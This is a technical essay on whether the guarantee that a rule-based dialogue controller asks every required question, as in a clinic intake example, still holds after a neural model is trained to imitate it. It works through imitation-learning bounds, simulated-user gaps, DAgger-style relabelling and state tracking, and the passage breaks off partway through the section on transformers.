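# Whether the guarantees of hand-written dialogue controllers survive when a neural agent is trained to imitate them

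## What a hand-written dialogue controller guarantees, and how a neural agent is trained to copy it

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with someone to get a particular job done, such as booking a table, filing an insurance claim or taking a patient's details before an appointment. In the classical design, developers write the controller, the part that decides what the system does next, as a set of rules, a flowchart or a state machine. At each turn the controller chooses a dialogue act, which is what the turn does (ask for a date, confirm a name) regardless of how it is worded. Because the controller's logic is written out, its developers can sometimes prove things about it, for instance that no conversation ends before every required question has been asked.

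Some developers now use the controller only to produce training data. They let it run thousands of conversations, train a neural model (the student) to imitate its decisions, and deploy only the student. Nobody wrote down the student's decision rule, so the proof about the controller does not apply to the student. The property might still hold for the student, or mostly hold, or fail for a few callers without anyone noticing.

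### Kinds of controller

The simplest controllers are finite-state machines, which can be drawn as flowcharts. The system is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state determines what the system says, and the caller's reply determines the next state.

Slot-filling controllers are more compact. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace them to GUS, a travel-planning system of 1977. The designer declares a frame, a collection of slots (destination, date, airline), and the controller asks for whatever is still empty. VoiceXML 2.0, a standard for telephone services published in 2004 by the W3C, the web's standards body, sets out the whole loop. The interpreter selects the first unfilled item on the form, prompts for it, processes the reply and starts again; when no unfilled item is left, it exits. If a field has a single prompt, the interpreter repeats it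 until the caller supplies a value. Designers can override this loop by giving an item a value in advance, so that the interpreter skips it, or by jumping straight to another item. The loop therefore guarantees that every item will be filled only if the form uses those devices carefully or not at all.

In a third kind of controller, a planner (a program that searches for a course of action leading to a goal) builds the graph for the designer. In *Generating Dialogue Agents via Automated Planning* (Botea, Muise and colleagues, 2019), the designer lists individual actions with their preconditions and possible outcomes, and the planner assembles them. This can save the designer a lot of work. In *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Muise, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019), seven declared actions for a car inspection became a graph of 63 nodes and 272 edges. The graph is as explicit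 as a hand-drawn flowchart and comes with a formal definition of correctness, which requires that every possible outcome of an action has an edge, that every action is applicable in every state where the plan calls for it, and that some path leads to the goal from every reachable node.

That last condition requires only that the user could answer in a way that reaches the goal. A user who keeps giving irrelevant replies will never reach it. Planners usually rule this out by assuming fairness, roughly that every outcome of an action has some chance of occurring, so repeated attempts eventually succeed. Muise and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for people, because asking someone the same question repeatedly may never produce an answer. One remedy they suggest is to limit the number of attempts and then make the system do something else.

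### Why some fields want predictable conversations

Botea and colleagues accept that an occasional wrong turn may be tolerable in some domains, but write that health, finance and human resources require "guarantees and predictability of results". For Muise and colleagues, also writing in 2019, the deciding requirement was that a business must be able to verify an agent released under its name. At the time, this ruled out most systems learned end to end.

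Sales of private Medicare plans to older and disabled people in the United States are a concrete example. The regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), lists what sales agents must discuss before enrolment begins in its *2026 Agent and Broker Training & Testing Guidelines*. The list includes whether the customer's doctors and pharmacy are in the plan's network, whether the plan covers their prescriptions, what the deductibles are, how to file a complaint, and the right to cancel. Omitting any required topic is a violation, even if the rest of the call goes well. Some disclosures must also come at a certain point in the call. Brokers who represent several insurers must disclose that they do not offer every plan in the area, according to *Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program Enhance Some Consumer Protections* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation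 KFF. The rule for 2027 lets them do so after the first minute of the call, but still before they discuss any specific plan benefits.

### A clinic intake with five questions

For example, a clinic's telephone system must ask each caller for five things: date of birth, reason for the visit, current medicines, allergies and an emergency contact. The controller keeps an explicit record in which it marks each item as open, answered or refused and counts how many times it has asked for it.

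```
start: all 5 items open, 0 attempts each
repeat:
    if no item is open: say goodbye and stop
    q = the first open item
    ask q, and add 1 to the attempts for q
    if the reply answers q:          mark q answered
    else if q has had 3 attempts:    mark q refused
```

So the controller asks, re-asks an unclear answer twice, and then moves on.

The controller is guaranteed to ask all five items. They all start out open, and the program changes an item's mark only in the last two lines, which it reaches only after asking that item. Any item that is no longer open has therefore been asked. The controller says goodbye only when no item is open, so by then it has asked all five. It always reaches the goodbye, because each pass through the loop uses up one attempt, and five items with three attempts each allow at most fifteen questions.

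This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the caller stays on the line. If the caller hangs up after the second question, three questions go unasked, even though the controller has broken no rule (it never closed with an item open). The second is that the system interprets answers correctly. In this strict version, a misheard reply cannot cause a skipped question, since the controller asks every item regardless of the replies, but it can make the record false, with "none" entered against allergies when the caller said "nuts".

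Interpreting callers correctly matters more once the controller accepts information they volunteer. VoiceXML permits this, and an example in the W3C standard fills in California as soon as a caller says Los Angeles, without asking for the state. A clinic controller built that way could mistake a remark about a cousin's penicillin allergy for the caller's own answer, mark the allergy question as answered, and never ask it.

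Small changes to the stopping rule also matter. The medical interview system in *Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews* (2025) ends the interview when the share of topics addressed reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 for thorough interviews and 0.80 for routine ones. With five topics, a threshold of 0.80 lets it stop after four. With fewer than a hundred topics, 0.99 requires all of them, but the system also caps the number of exchanges and ends the interview at the cap even if topics remain. The follow-up chatbot in *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025) is closer to the clinic controller because its flow control regroups the items that yielded no usable answer and asks them again.

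### The coverage guarantee and its neighbours

The coverage guarantee is the property that, for every user behaviour within the stated assumptions, the system raises every required item before it closes the conversation. Written out, with U for the set of permitted behaviours and R for the required items:

for every u in U and every r in R, the system raises r before it closes with u.

The guarantee covers every u, so a single counterexample would refute it. In the clinic, each of the five items can end in four ways (a clear answer at the first, second or third asking, or a refusal), so the conversation can take 4⁵ = 1,024 different courses. The guarantee holds for all of them, including the one in which the caller evades every question.

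An ordering rule requires that one thing never happen before another. *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evaluating healthcare calls, defines this separately from the requirement that every necessary step be completed. It divides a call into phases, such as confirming identity or explaining the co-payment, and notes where each phase starts and finishes. Its Coverage check passes if every required phase reached a valid finish. Its OrderSafe check passes if no safety-critical phase started before the phases it depends on had finished. In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly states a patient's co-payment but confirms the patient's identity only afterwards, which breaks US privacy rules. A system can fail either check while passing the other. A clinic system that reads out test results before asking for a date of birth breaks an ordering rule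 even if it goes on to ask all five questions. A system that hangs up straight after the greeting leaves the questions unasked but breaks no ordering rule.

Each of these checks applies to one finished conversation, but the coverage guarantee applies to every possible conversation. A thousand calls that pass the check are therefore good evidence for the guarantee but don't prove it.

An average score is even weaker evidence that a guarantee holds. If a student raises an average of 4.95 of the five clinic items per call, it scores 99%, yet one caller in twenty could never be asked about allergies. Those callers could all be people who declined to say what medicines they take, the group a clinic would least like to miss. A silent loss occurs when a guarantee disappears in this way, without showing up in the training loss, the average scores or the ordinary tests.

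### The imitation pipeline

*Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2018) describes an early and clear version of the pipeline, developed at Google and called Machines Talking To Machines. The controller is a finite-state machine that moves through a fixed sequence of sub-dialogues: gather preferences, query a database, offer a match, complete the purchase. It talks to a user simulator, a program that plays the customer. The framework gives the simulator a goal (two tickets, tomorrow, any cinema) and a profile that determines, for example, whether the customer states everything at once or one detail at a time. The two programs exchange dialogue acts until the simulator achieves its goal and says goodbye, or until they reach a maximum number of turns. Simple templates turn the acts into stilted English, crowd workers rewrite it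 to sound natural, and other workers check that the meaning hasn't changed.

The saved transcripts then serve as training data for a neural model, which learns to produce the agent's next turn from the conversation so far. After training, the controller is no longer used. Shah and colleagues describe this as distilling expert knowledge into a learned network. Compiled agents, the present-day versions of this design, follow the same steps with a large language model writing the dialogue.

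Bare transcripts omit the controller's record of open items. The clinic proof relied entirely on that record, which determines when the controller closes. To close at the right moment, a student trained only on the transcripts has to infer from the words what it has already asked. Some pipelines make this easier by supplying labels. The Google transcripts, for example, are annotated with the dialogue state at each turn, and developers can use these annotations to train a separate tracking component.

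Shah and colleagues argued that because the developer controls the simulator, the training data contain all the expected behaviours and no others, and an agent trained on them can go live with a "guaranteed minimum task completion rate". They offered no measurement to support the claim about the agent, since they trained and tested none. Instead, they compared their 1,116 restaurant training dialogues with an older restaurant dataset, finding almost three times as many distinct turn-to-turn transitions per turn in their own, and asked crowd workers to rate how natural and clear the dialogues were. Even if the minimum completion rate were guaranteed, it would concern only the share of conversations that succeed, which is much weaker than the coverage guarantee.

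They did measure training exposure, which is how much of the controller's branches, and of possible user behaviour, the training dialogues contain. (They call it "coverage".) Exposure can be low where a guarantee is most useful. Suppose the clinic's simulated callers give an unclear reply one time in ten, independently each time. Refusing the allergy question takes three unclear replies in a row, which happens in one dialogue in a thousand. A training set of 3,000 dialogues, the size of the collection that Shah and colleagues released, would contain about three examples. Dialogues in which a caller refuses two items would occur about once in 100,000, so the student's training set probably contains none, though the controller handles them without difficulty. Even full exposure would not guarantee correct behaviour, because a model can be trained on all 1,024 courses and still get some of them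 wrong.

The simulator also cannot produce every kind of user behaviour. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) calls the gap between simulators and humans the major limitation of optimising dialogue systems on simulated users, and reports that systems overfitted to one simulator often do badly with another simulator or with real people.

### Staying inside the simulated dialogues

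*A Few-Shot Semantic Parser for Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues with the Precise ThingTalk Representation* (Campagna, Semnani et al., 2020) represents each conversation in a formal language, ThingTalk. Let D be the set of all dialogues that ThingTalk can express, and D_Sim the subset that the paper's simulator can generate. The simulator takes any dialogue in D_Sim and adds a user turn. The agent, a hand-written state machine, takes the dialogue and the user's turn and returns a longer dialogue. If the original dialogue was in D_Sim, the longer one is guaranteed to be in D_Sim too.

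This is a closure property, which follows by induction. The empty dialogue is in D_Sim. If the dialogue so far is in D_Sim, the simulator can add a user turn, and the agent's reply produces another dialogue in D_Sim. The agent therefore never takes a simulated dialogue to a point where the simulator cannot continue, and a developer who generates enough dialogues can in principle expose a model to anything the simulator and agent will do.

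The guarantee depends on users behaving like the simulator, and real users sometimes don't. Campagna and colleagues checked their simulator against conversations in which one person played the customer and another the agent, and found that 14.7% of the turns in their validation set fell outside the simulation. Their trained parser, which translates what the user says into ThingTalk, got 62.7% of those turns exactly right, compared with 82.4% of the turns that the simulator could have produced but that had no match in the training data. It got only 25% right when the user abandoned a booking halfway, which the simulator never does, but such turns were only 0.5% of the total.

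The other limit matters more for imitation. In the ThingTalk system, only the parser is a neural model. The same hand-written code chooses the agent's next act in training and in deployment, so the agent's half of the closure property still holds in deployment. If a student replaces that code, whether its half holds has to be tested. A student can leave D_Sim by making one choice the controller would never have made, even when the caller does nothing unusual.

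### Why take the controller out

Most developers leave the controller in place, which seems sensible given all this. Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, count more than 290,000 GitHub stars for frameworks that keep an orchestrator (software that gives a language model its current step at each turn) and about 3,000 for research projects that train the procedure into the model. They argue that developers should reconsider, mainly because of cost. Their small trained models cost between 1/128 and 1/462 as much per conversation as a frontier model with the whole flowchart in its prompt. That comparison is between two language models. The clinic controller is a few lines of code and costs almost nothing to run, so the expensive part is the large model that generates the replies.

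The evidence that the trained model is faster than an orchestrated frontier model is mixed. In an insurance-claims task, the trained model finished a conversation in 43 seconds on average, compared with 121 for the frontier model. In a travel-booking task, it took 69 seconds compared with 65, partly because its conversations ran longer.

An older complaint about hand-written controllers is that they are rigid, because whoever writes one has to anticipate what callers will do, and callers often do something unexpected. *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026) compared a fixed form with a language model that chose each next question in a psychiatric intake, both limited to 20 turns. With guarded patients who gave short answers, the form's accuracy fell sharply, while the model still recovered 89% of the clinical information. But the form asked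 only one question per topic, and much of the drop may come from never re-asking, which a hand-written controller can do, as the clinic's does.

The same trade appears in research on overseeing AI systems. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, a person assisted by copies of a model works slowly through a hard question in pieces. Developers then train a faster model to imitate the answers. People can supervise the slow process, and the scheme's safety depends on whether the faster model keeps the properties they secured there.

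### What it would mean for the guarantee to survive

Under the strictest definition, the guarantee survives if the student raises every item with every permitted caller, as the controller does. The Medicare list, read literally, requires this of sales agents, though presumably no human agent achieves it.

A weaker sense of guarantee allows some failures but requires that the probability of a conversation ending with an item unasked be at most some small number ε. At ε = 0.1%, a clinic with 10,000 calls a year should expect at most ten incomplete ones. Such a bound always applies to a particular population of callers, so one that holds for simulated callers may not hold for real ones. Even if it holds for callers overall, the student may fail every time for some group of them. Imitation theory provides bounds of this type, calculated from how often the student's choices differ from the controller's.

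The weakest form of survival is survival on average, where the student raises nearly all the items in nearly all the calls. Most published evaluations measure something like this, and a clinic could not use it to identify the callers whom the student never asked about their allergies.

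## What imitation theory says about a copied guarantee

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how well a student can copy an expert's decisions. Most of its results come from work on robots, games and driving, but the expert can also be a dialogue controller. In that case, the theory gives an upper limit on how often the student leaves out a required item. The limit depends on the disagreement rate, d, which is the share of turns in dialogues run by the controller at which the student would choose a different dialogue act. To measure d, a developer lets the controller handle a batch of calls and records which act the student would have chosen at each turn.

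### Identical until the first disagreement

Suppose the controller is deterministic (the same record always leads to the same act), the callers come from a fixed population, and every call lasts T turns. Imagine one caller who rings the controller once and the student once, and who reacts the same way whenever they hear the same thing.

1. While the student picks the controller's act, the caller hears the same question and gives the same reply. The two calls therefore stay identical until the student first disagrees.
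2. If the student never disagrees, its call is the controller's call, and the controller asks every item. An item can go missing only in a call with at least one disagreement.
3. Up to the first disagreement, the student's call matches the controller's. The controller's dialogues are therefore enough to find out how often a first disagreement occurs.
4. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in T turns is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. Their average is d, so the sum is T × d.

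In one line:

P(an item is missed) ≤ P(at least one disagreement) ≤ T × d

The last step doesn't assume that disagreements are independent. If calls vary in length, T can be the average length.

If each call has 20 turns and the student disagrees with the controller on 0.5% of turns, the student misses an item in at most 20 × 0.005 = 10% of calls. In a thousand calls, the controller takes 20,000 turns and the student disagrees at 100 of them. In the worst case, each disagreement falls in a different call and makes the student miss an item. About 9.5% of calls would contain a disagreement if disagreements were independent across turns, but only 2% would if they came in clusters of five within a call.

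With 20-turn calls, an agent that agrees with the controller on 99.5% of turns could still leave up to one call in ten incomplete. For the bound to guarantee at most one incomplete call in a thousand, a clinic needs a disagreement rate d of at most 0.005%, or one turn in 20,000. Once d reaches 1/T (5% for 20 turns), the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative.

No general argument can improve on T × d, because some students reach it. Suppose a student copies the controller perfectly in 20-turn calls, except that in one call out of ten it says goodbye instead of asking the last question. It disagrees with the controller at 0.5% of turns and misses an item in 10% of calls, which is exactly T × d.

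Many disagreements do less damage. A student that asks about allergies before medicines, when the controller would do the reverse, still asks about both. A student that skips allergies can return to them any time before the goodbye. In these cases T × d overstates the failures, sometimes by a lot. But a broken ordering rule can't be repaired later in the call.

But it would be risky to count on the student going back. The clinic controller always works down its list, so its dialogues never contain an item that it has skipped and left open. "Ask the first open item" and "when you're done with an item, ask the next one on the list" fit those dialogues equally well. A student that has learned the second rule will never return to a question it skipped. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) reports a similar problem in robotics, based on tracking what happens after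 an error enters a robot policy trained by imitation. States in which the error reliably died out were uncommon, and the paper concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly instead of expecting it to emerge from standard imitation.

### Why the older bound grows with T²

The best-known result in this field, from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), looks worse than T × d. It shows that a student's extra cost over its expert can grow with the square of the task's length, up to T² × d when each turn can cost at most 1.

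The first bound, T × d, limits the chance that the student makes any mistake during a call, while Ross and Bagnell's bound, T² × d, limits the average number of bad turns. A student that goes wrong at the third turn may keep going wrong for the rest of the call, because its mistake takes it into situations that the expert's demonstrations never showed. Researchers call this compounding error. One mistake can therefore lead to up to T bad turns, and multiplying T by the T × d chance of a mistake gives T² × d. In the 20-turn example, the bound is 400 × 0.005 = 2 bad turns per call on average.

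Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a more careful version of the sum. If the student has probability d of making its first error on any turn it reaches without one, that error falls on turn t with probability d(1 − d)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it gets that turn and every later one wrong, which is T − t + 1 turns. Over a 20-turn call, the expected number of bad turns is about one, or half of T² × d, and it still grows with T² while d is small.

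Leaving out the allergy question counts as a single failure, however many confused turns follow. The penalty is at most 1 for the whole call, so the second factor of T disappears. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) cover both cases with one formula: the student's extra penalty is at most R times the chance of any disagreement in the dialogue, where R is the largest penalty a whole dialogue can receive. This leads to T × d when R = 1 and T² × d when R = T. They also prove that the chance of any disagreement is the same whether the expert or the student runs the dialogue, so a developer can measure it before letting the student talk to anyone.

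The argument relies on dialogue acts being discrete, because a student can then match the controller exactly for many turns in a row. A robot arm is nearly always off by a fraction of a millimetre, and such errors can compound. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that in continuous control, error can grow as fast as 2^T even when the student does well on the expert's own data.

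### How many dialogues it takes

Neither bound gives a way to make d small. Rajaraman and colleagues studied how well any student can do with N recorded dialogues when it must learn the right act separately for each state, meaning each situation in which the expert chooses. With S states, they bound the disagreement rate by roughly S/N and the extra cost by roughly S × T²/N. They also prove that no learning method can beat the second bound in the worst case, even with a deterministic expert, because the student can only guess in states missing from the data.

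The clinic controller's record, with its marks and attempt counts, can take 2,047 forms. Ignoring constant factors, a student that had to learn each form separately would need about 400,000 dialogues to bring this bound down to 0.5%. With 3,000 dialogues, the bound is about 68%, which is too high to be useful.

Luckily, students share what they learn across situations. The controller's 2,047 records lead to only six different acts, and one short rule covers them all. Foster and colleagues analyse students of this kind, trained with the logarithmic loss that is standard for language models. The loss at each turn is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the expert's act. Added up over a dialogue, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the expert's whole sequence of acts. Training therefore fits entire dialogues, and Foster and colleagues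 can bound the chance of failure in a dialogue directly, without first bounding d and then multiplying by T. With n training dialogues and a set of M candidate rules that includes the expert's, the extra cost is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

For example, with R = 1, a million candidate rules and 95% confidence, training on 3,000 dialogues guarantees that the student misses an item in at most 4.7% of calls, and training on 140,000 lowers this to 0.1%. The length of the call doesn't appear in the formula. Foster and colleagues tested this prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the student's shortfall did not grow as they made the tasks longer. The result mostly held in simplified experiments with language generation.

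These numbers only illustrate how the bound behaves. A developer couldn't use them for a real student, because a large language model can represent far more than a million rules and nobody knows what M should be for one. The theorem also has two conditions that a dialogue pipeline can break.

One condition is that the student can represent the controller's rule exactly. A model may fail to do so if it is small or lacks information the controller uses. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that the dependence on length T then returns. They prove that, for any training objective that adds up losses token by token, the gap between the trained student and the best student its architecture allows can grow at least in proportion to T. A different statistical method avoids this in principle, but it is impractical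 to compute.

The other condition is that the demonstrations must be clean. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose recorded act is wrong with some probability η at each turn. To match the clean expert from recordings alone, a student needs roughly (1 − η)^(−T) times as many dialogues, where T is the number of turns. Over 20 turns, 5% noise multiplies the data requirement by about three, and 20% noise by about a hundred. A controller makes no random errors, but rewording its acts can introduce them. If a crowd worker or language model drops a question while rewording, the agent appears to skip that question in the training dialogue.

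### From every caller to the average caller

The controller asks every item of every permitted caller. Even with clean data and a student that can represent this rule, imitation theory bounds only the share of callers for whom the student omits an item, when callers are drawn at random from the population behind the training dialogues. It does not limit how badly the student can fail with any particular caller.

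Suppose a certain type of caller accounts for 0.1% of dialogues, and the student chooses the wrong act at every turn with these callers but handles everyone else perfectly. It still agrees with the controller on 99.9% of turns. If its only error is skipping the allergy question with these callers, at one turn out of 20, agreement rises to 99.995% and the failure is even harder to see. The clinic would still meet a target of at most one incomplete call in a thousand, because the target limits only the number of incomplete calls, not which callers they affect.

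The bound does imply something about a group, but it gets weaker as the group gets smaller. If a group makes up a share p of the callers, then

P(an item is missed, given the group) ≤ T × d / p

For a group of 0.1% and the earlier figures of 20 turns and 0.5%, the right-hand side is 10,000%, so the bound rules out nothing. To be sure from d alone that the student fails at most 1% of this group, a developer would need a disagreement rate of one turn in two million. Confirming a rate that low would take an enormous number of test calls.

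Failures will probably also be concentrated in small groups of callers. In Rajaraman and colleagues' analysis, a student that copies the expert wherever it can loses performance only in dialogues that reach a state missing from its training data. These dialogues mostly involve unusual callers, such as the one in a thousand who refuses to answer the clinic's allergy question.

A developer who controls the simulator can address this by choosing the population of dialogues over which d is measured. If each of the clinic conversation's 1,024 courses appears equally often in the test dialogues, a student that goes wrong on one course disagrees with the controller in about 0.1% of dialogues, even if real callers never take that course. If a deterministic student agrees with the controller throughout all 1,024, the guarantee again covers every course, but only for the wordings in the test, and callers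 can say the same thing in many other ways.

### Words, acts and real callers

The derivation also assumed that the two calls stay identical while the acts match, which holds only if developers count disagreements between dialogue acts rather than between words. A student that writes its own sentences will rarely reproduce the training text word for word, so a word-by-word comparison finds disagreement almost everywhere and makes the bound useless. Missing a real disagreement is worse. Two replies can share nearly all their words and still perform different acts, as when one ends "and your emergency contact?" and the other ends "and goodbye", and average next-token accuracy hardly registers the difference.

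But callers respond to the wording of a question as well as to the act it performs. Someone with a nut allergy may answer yes to "Any allergies?" and no to "Are you allergic to any medicines?", though both sentences perform the same act. *Replicating Complex Dialogue Policy of Humans via Offline Imitation Learning* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that small differences in what a system says can lead to large differences in what follows. If the student phrases a question differently, the two calls can diverge before the student chooses a different act from the controller. The student then faces replies that the controller's test dialogues never contained, and the measured d no longer applies.

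One remedy is to measure d in dialogues where the controller chooses each act and the student puts it into words. The caller then hears the student's phrasing throughout, so the argument holds again when these dialogues replace the originals.

Sun and colleagues' results also illustrate how much easier a program is to copy than a person. On a Chinese dataset of recommendation dialogues, a standard supervised model predicted the human agent's act correctly 91% of the time. With a disagreement rate of 9%, T × d passes 100% by the twelfth turn. On MultiWOZ, a large English collection in which an agent may combine several acts in one turn, the same kind of model predicted the exact combination 19% of the time. A disagreement rate below 1% is at least conceivable for a copied controller because, unlike people, a controller doesn't make different choices in similar situations.

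How often the student disagrees with the controller also depends on how it selects its act. If it gives the right act a probability of 99.5% at every turn, it disagrees at 0.5% of turns when it samples from its distribution and at none when it always takes the most probable act. There is little reason to sample acts when copying a deterministic controller, even if some variety in the wording is welcome.

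The last premise is that the callers in deployment resemble those in training, which studies of simulated users give reason to doubt. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators built on language models with 451 people who played the user in 165 customer-service-style tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and they showed too little frustration and ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, though combining simulators with complementary behaviour narrowed it. This mismatch is especially harmful for the clinic because the controller's rules for re-asking and giving up exist for evasive callers, and an overly cooperative simulator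 produces too few of them.

The bound weakens when the mix of real callers differs from the simulated mix. If no kind of caller is more than w times as common in reality as in the simulation, the student misses an item in at most a fraction w × T × d of real calls. With w = 5, the 10% bound from the worked example becomes 50%. If some real callers have no counterpart in the simulation, no finite w exists and the bound no longer holds.

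More simulated data won't help with those callers. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that even infinite data from one environment can't determine what the expert would do in states that occur only in another. They propose a student that stops when the expert's demonstrations don't settle what to do next. Training produces a main student and a small set of alternatives, all consistent with those demonstrations. At each turn, the main student continues only if every alternative would do the same thing. The alternatives have to be chosen using recordings of the expert in the new environment, but these recordings needn't include its decisions. They prove that this student rarely stops under training conditions and does about as well as the expert until it stops.

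In a clinic, an agent that stops would have to pass the call to a person or back to the controller, since hanging up would leave the remaining questions unasked. The method could also take a lot of computation to run, because a 1% tolerance for stopping too late may require up to a hundred rivals.

A clinic that used its controller with real callers before training the student has a simpler option. It can replay the saved calls, record the student's act at each turn, and measure d on the population it cares about. The measurement remains valid as long as the clinic's callers, and how they react to the system's wording, stay the same.

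### Labelling the student's own dialogues

So far, the student has been trained only on dialogues that the controller ran. Those dialogues don't show what to do after the student makes a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced a method called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") to address this problem. In the clinic, it would work as follows.

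1. Train a first student on the controller's dialogues.
2. Let the student talk to simulated callers. In early rounds the controller can take some of the turns, so that a weak student doesn't wander off immediately.
3. At every turn of these new dialogues, ask the controller which act it would choose, and save the answer as a label, whatever the student did.
4. Add the labelled turns to all the earlier data, train again, and go back to step 2.

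If the student skips allergies and moves on to the emergency contact, the controller labels the next turn "ask about allergies". After a few rounds, the training data contain many skipped questions, each labelled with the question to go back to. The data then fit the rule "ask the first open item" but not the rule "ask the next one on the list".

Ross and colleagues' guarantee for this kind of training uses a quantity u, the largest penalty a single wrong act can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If e is the disagreement rate in the student's own dialogues, the student's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most u × T × e. When the expert can undo mistakes quickly, u is small and the extra penalty grows with T instead of T². In the clinic, a wrong question adds no penalty by this measure, since a controller that took over would ask whatever was still open. The only act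 it couldn't undo is a goodbye with an item open, so extra labels are most useful for the decision to close.

Later theory finds less benefit in letting the student question the expert during training. Rajaraman and colleagues' worst-case limit applies even to students that can do so. Foster and colleagues prove that, if the student can represent the expert's rule, no such method beats ordinary log-loss training in general. Yet in practice, training on the student's own dialogues often works better. Sriraman and colleagues suggest noise in the expert's behavior as one explanation. With a noisy expert, the amount of data needed grows polynomially with T, rather than exponentially, if the student can ask for labels in the states it reaches. In their experiments on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems, such training clearly beat learning from recordings when the expert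 was noisy and roughly matched it when the expert was clean.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to language models that fix software bugs over many turns. The trained models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 points higher than the best alternative training method achieved. On a second set of 100 problems, the gains were 1 and 3 problems. These are all average success rates, so they don't show whether DAgger helps with rare cases.

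The strongest alternative in that comparison was on-policy distillation, a close relative of DAgger. The student writes a response, and a teacher model gives its own next-token probabilities at each point in that response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026), the developers of Qwen3, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 all use this method.

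Fu and colleagues also found that the variety of situations the student gets into matters more than the number of tasks. They sorted the situations that arise in full training into 200 clusters. Repeated attempts at a single mathematics problem reached 71.5% of the clusters. Training on 16 dissimilar problems reached 98.9% and matched the accuracy of training on about 17,000 problems. A clinic could similarly choose simulated callers for the different mistakes they provoke. But the 16 problems still missed some clusters, and an average accuracy score wouldn't show what the student does in those situations.

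A controller only chooses acts, so it can't supply probabilities for every word. DAgger and the method in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) need only the chosen acts. In the latter, the student handles the first five or ten turns, the teacher takes over for up to five more, and the student trains only on the teacher's turns. This helps when the student's mistakes lead to situations where a teacher's token-by-token corrections are of little use. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, on-policy distillation, which relies on such corrections, left a small student at 0.0% success. Training on the teacher's continuations raised it to 7.5%, about half the teacher's 15.6%.

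A developer can use a hand-written controller to label a million training turns with almost no effort, including turns from dialogues that never took place. Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022), in *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*, trained simulated humanoids by slightly altering recorded situations and getting a new action from the expert for each one, which greatly reduced the number of recordings they needed. The altered situations must be relabelled. If a developer deletes the allergy exchange from a clinic transcript but keeps the old label, "ask for the emergency contact", the neural agent learns to skip allergies. The controller would label the altered transcript "ask about allergies".

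All this assumes that the controller can work out where it is in a conversation it didn't run. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, warn that even a capable teacher can mislead a student after the student has made an error, and that its guidance is only as good as what it knows about the student's situation. The clinic controller knows the situation only through its record, which it normally updates as it asks each question. To label a dialogue run by the student, it has to rebuild the record from the transcript:

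```
start: all 5 items open, 0 attempts each
for each earlier turn in the transcript:
    find the item q that the student asked, if any
    add 1 to the attempts for q
    if the reply answers q:              mark q answered
    else if q has had 3 attempts:        mark q refused
label = the first open item, or goodbye if none is open
```

The step "find the item q that the student asked" is hard to implement. If the student asks "Any medicines or allergies I should know about?" and the caller says "no", the program has to decide whether this settles one item, both or neither. If it wrongly marks allergies as answered, its label will train the student to leave them out, and the error will recur whenever the same phrasing comes up. This is worse than random noise because more data won't average it away.

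Slot-filling controllers such as the clinic program choose from a list of open items, so they can resume from any combination of open and closed ones, but some other controllers can't. A flowchart, for example, may have no box for a caller who has given an emergency contact but no date of birth, because no path through the chart leads there. Its designer would have to add rules for situations that the chart was meant to prevent.

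Developers can avoid part of the problem by having the student output its act as a label before each sentence. The controller can then update its record from the labels and interpret only the caller's replies, as before. This works as long as the labels match the sentences. A student that outputs "ask about allergies" and then asks only about medicines will corrupt the record, as a misread transcript would.

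## Whether the trained model keeps the controller's record of what has been covered

A student trained only on transcripts has to work out from the text, at every turn, which items are still open.

In the basic clinic program, the transcript is enough to determine what has been covered. But many real controllers also use information that never appears in the transcript, such as the speech recogniser's confidence or the caller's phone number. A model trained on text alone can't recover that information, however well it learns.

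### Recomputing the record from the transcript

Most students are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute before producing its next word when each step depends on the last. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes how a model that tracks a state which depends on the previous one has to represent each new state in a higher layer, until it runs out of layers. The clinic's record doesn't need such a chain, because a student can find out whether allergies are still open by looking back for the allergy question and the replies to it, without first working out what happened with medicines.

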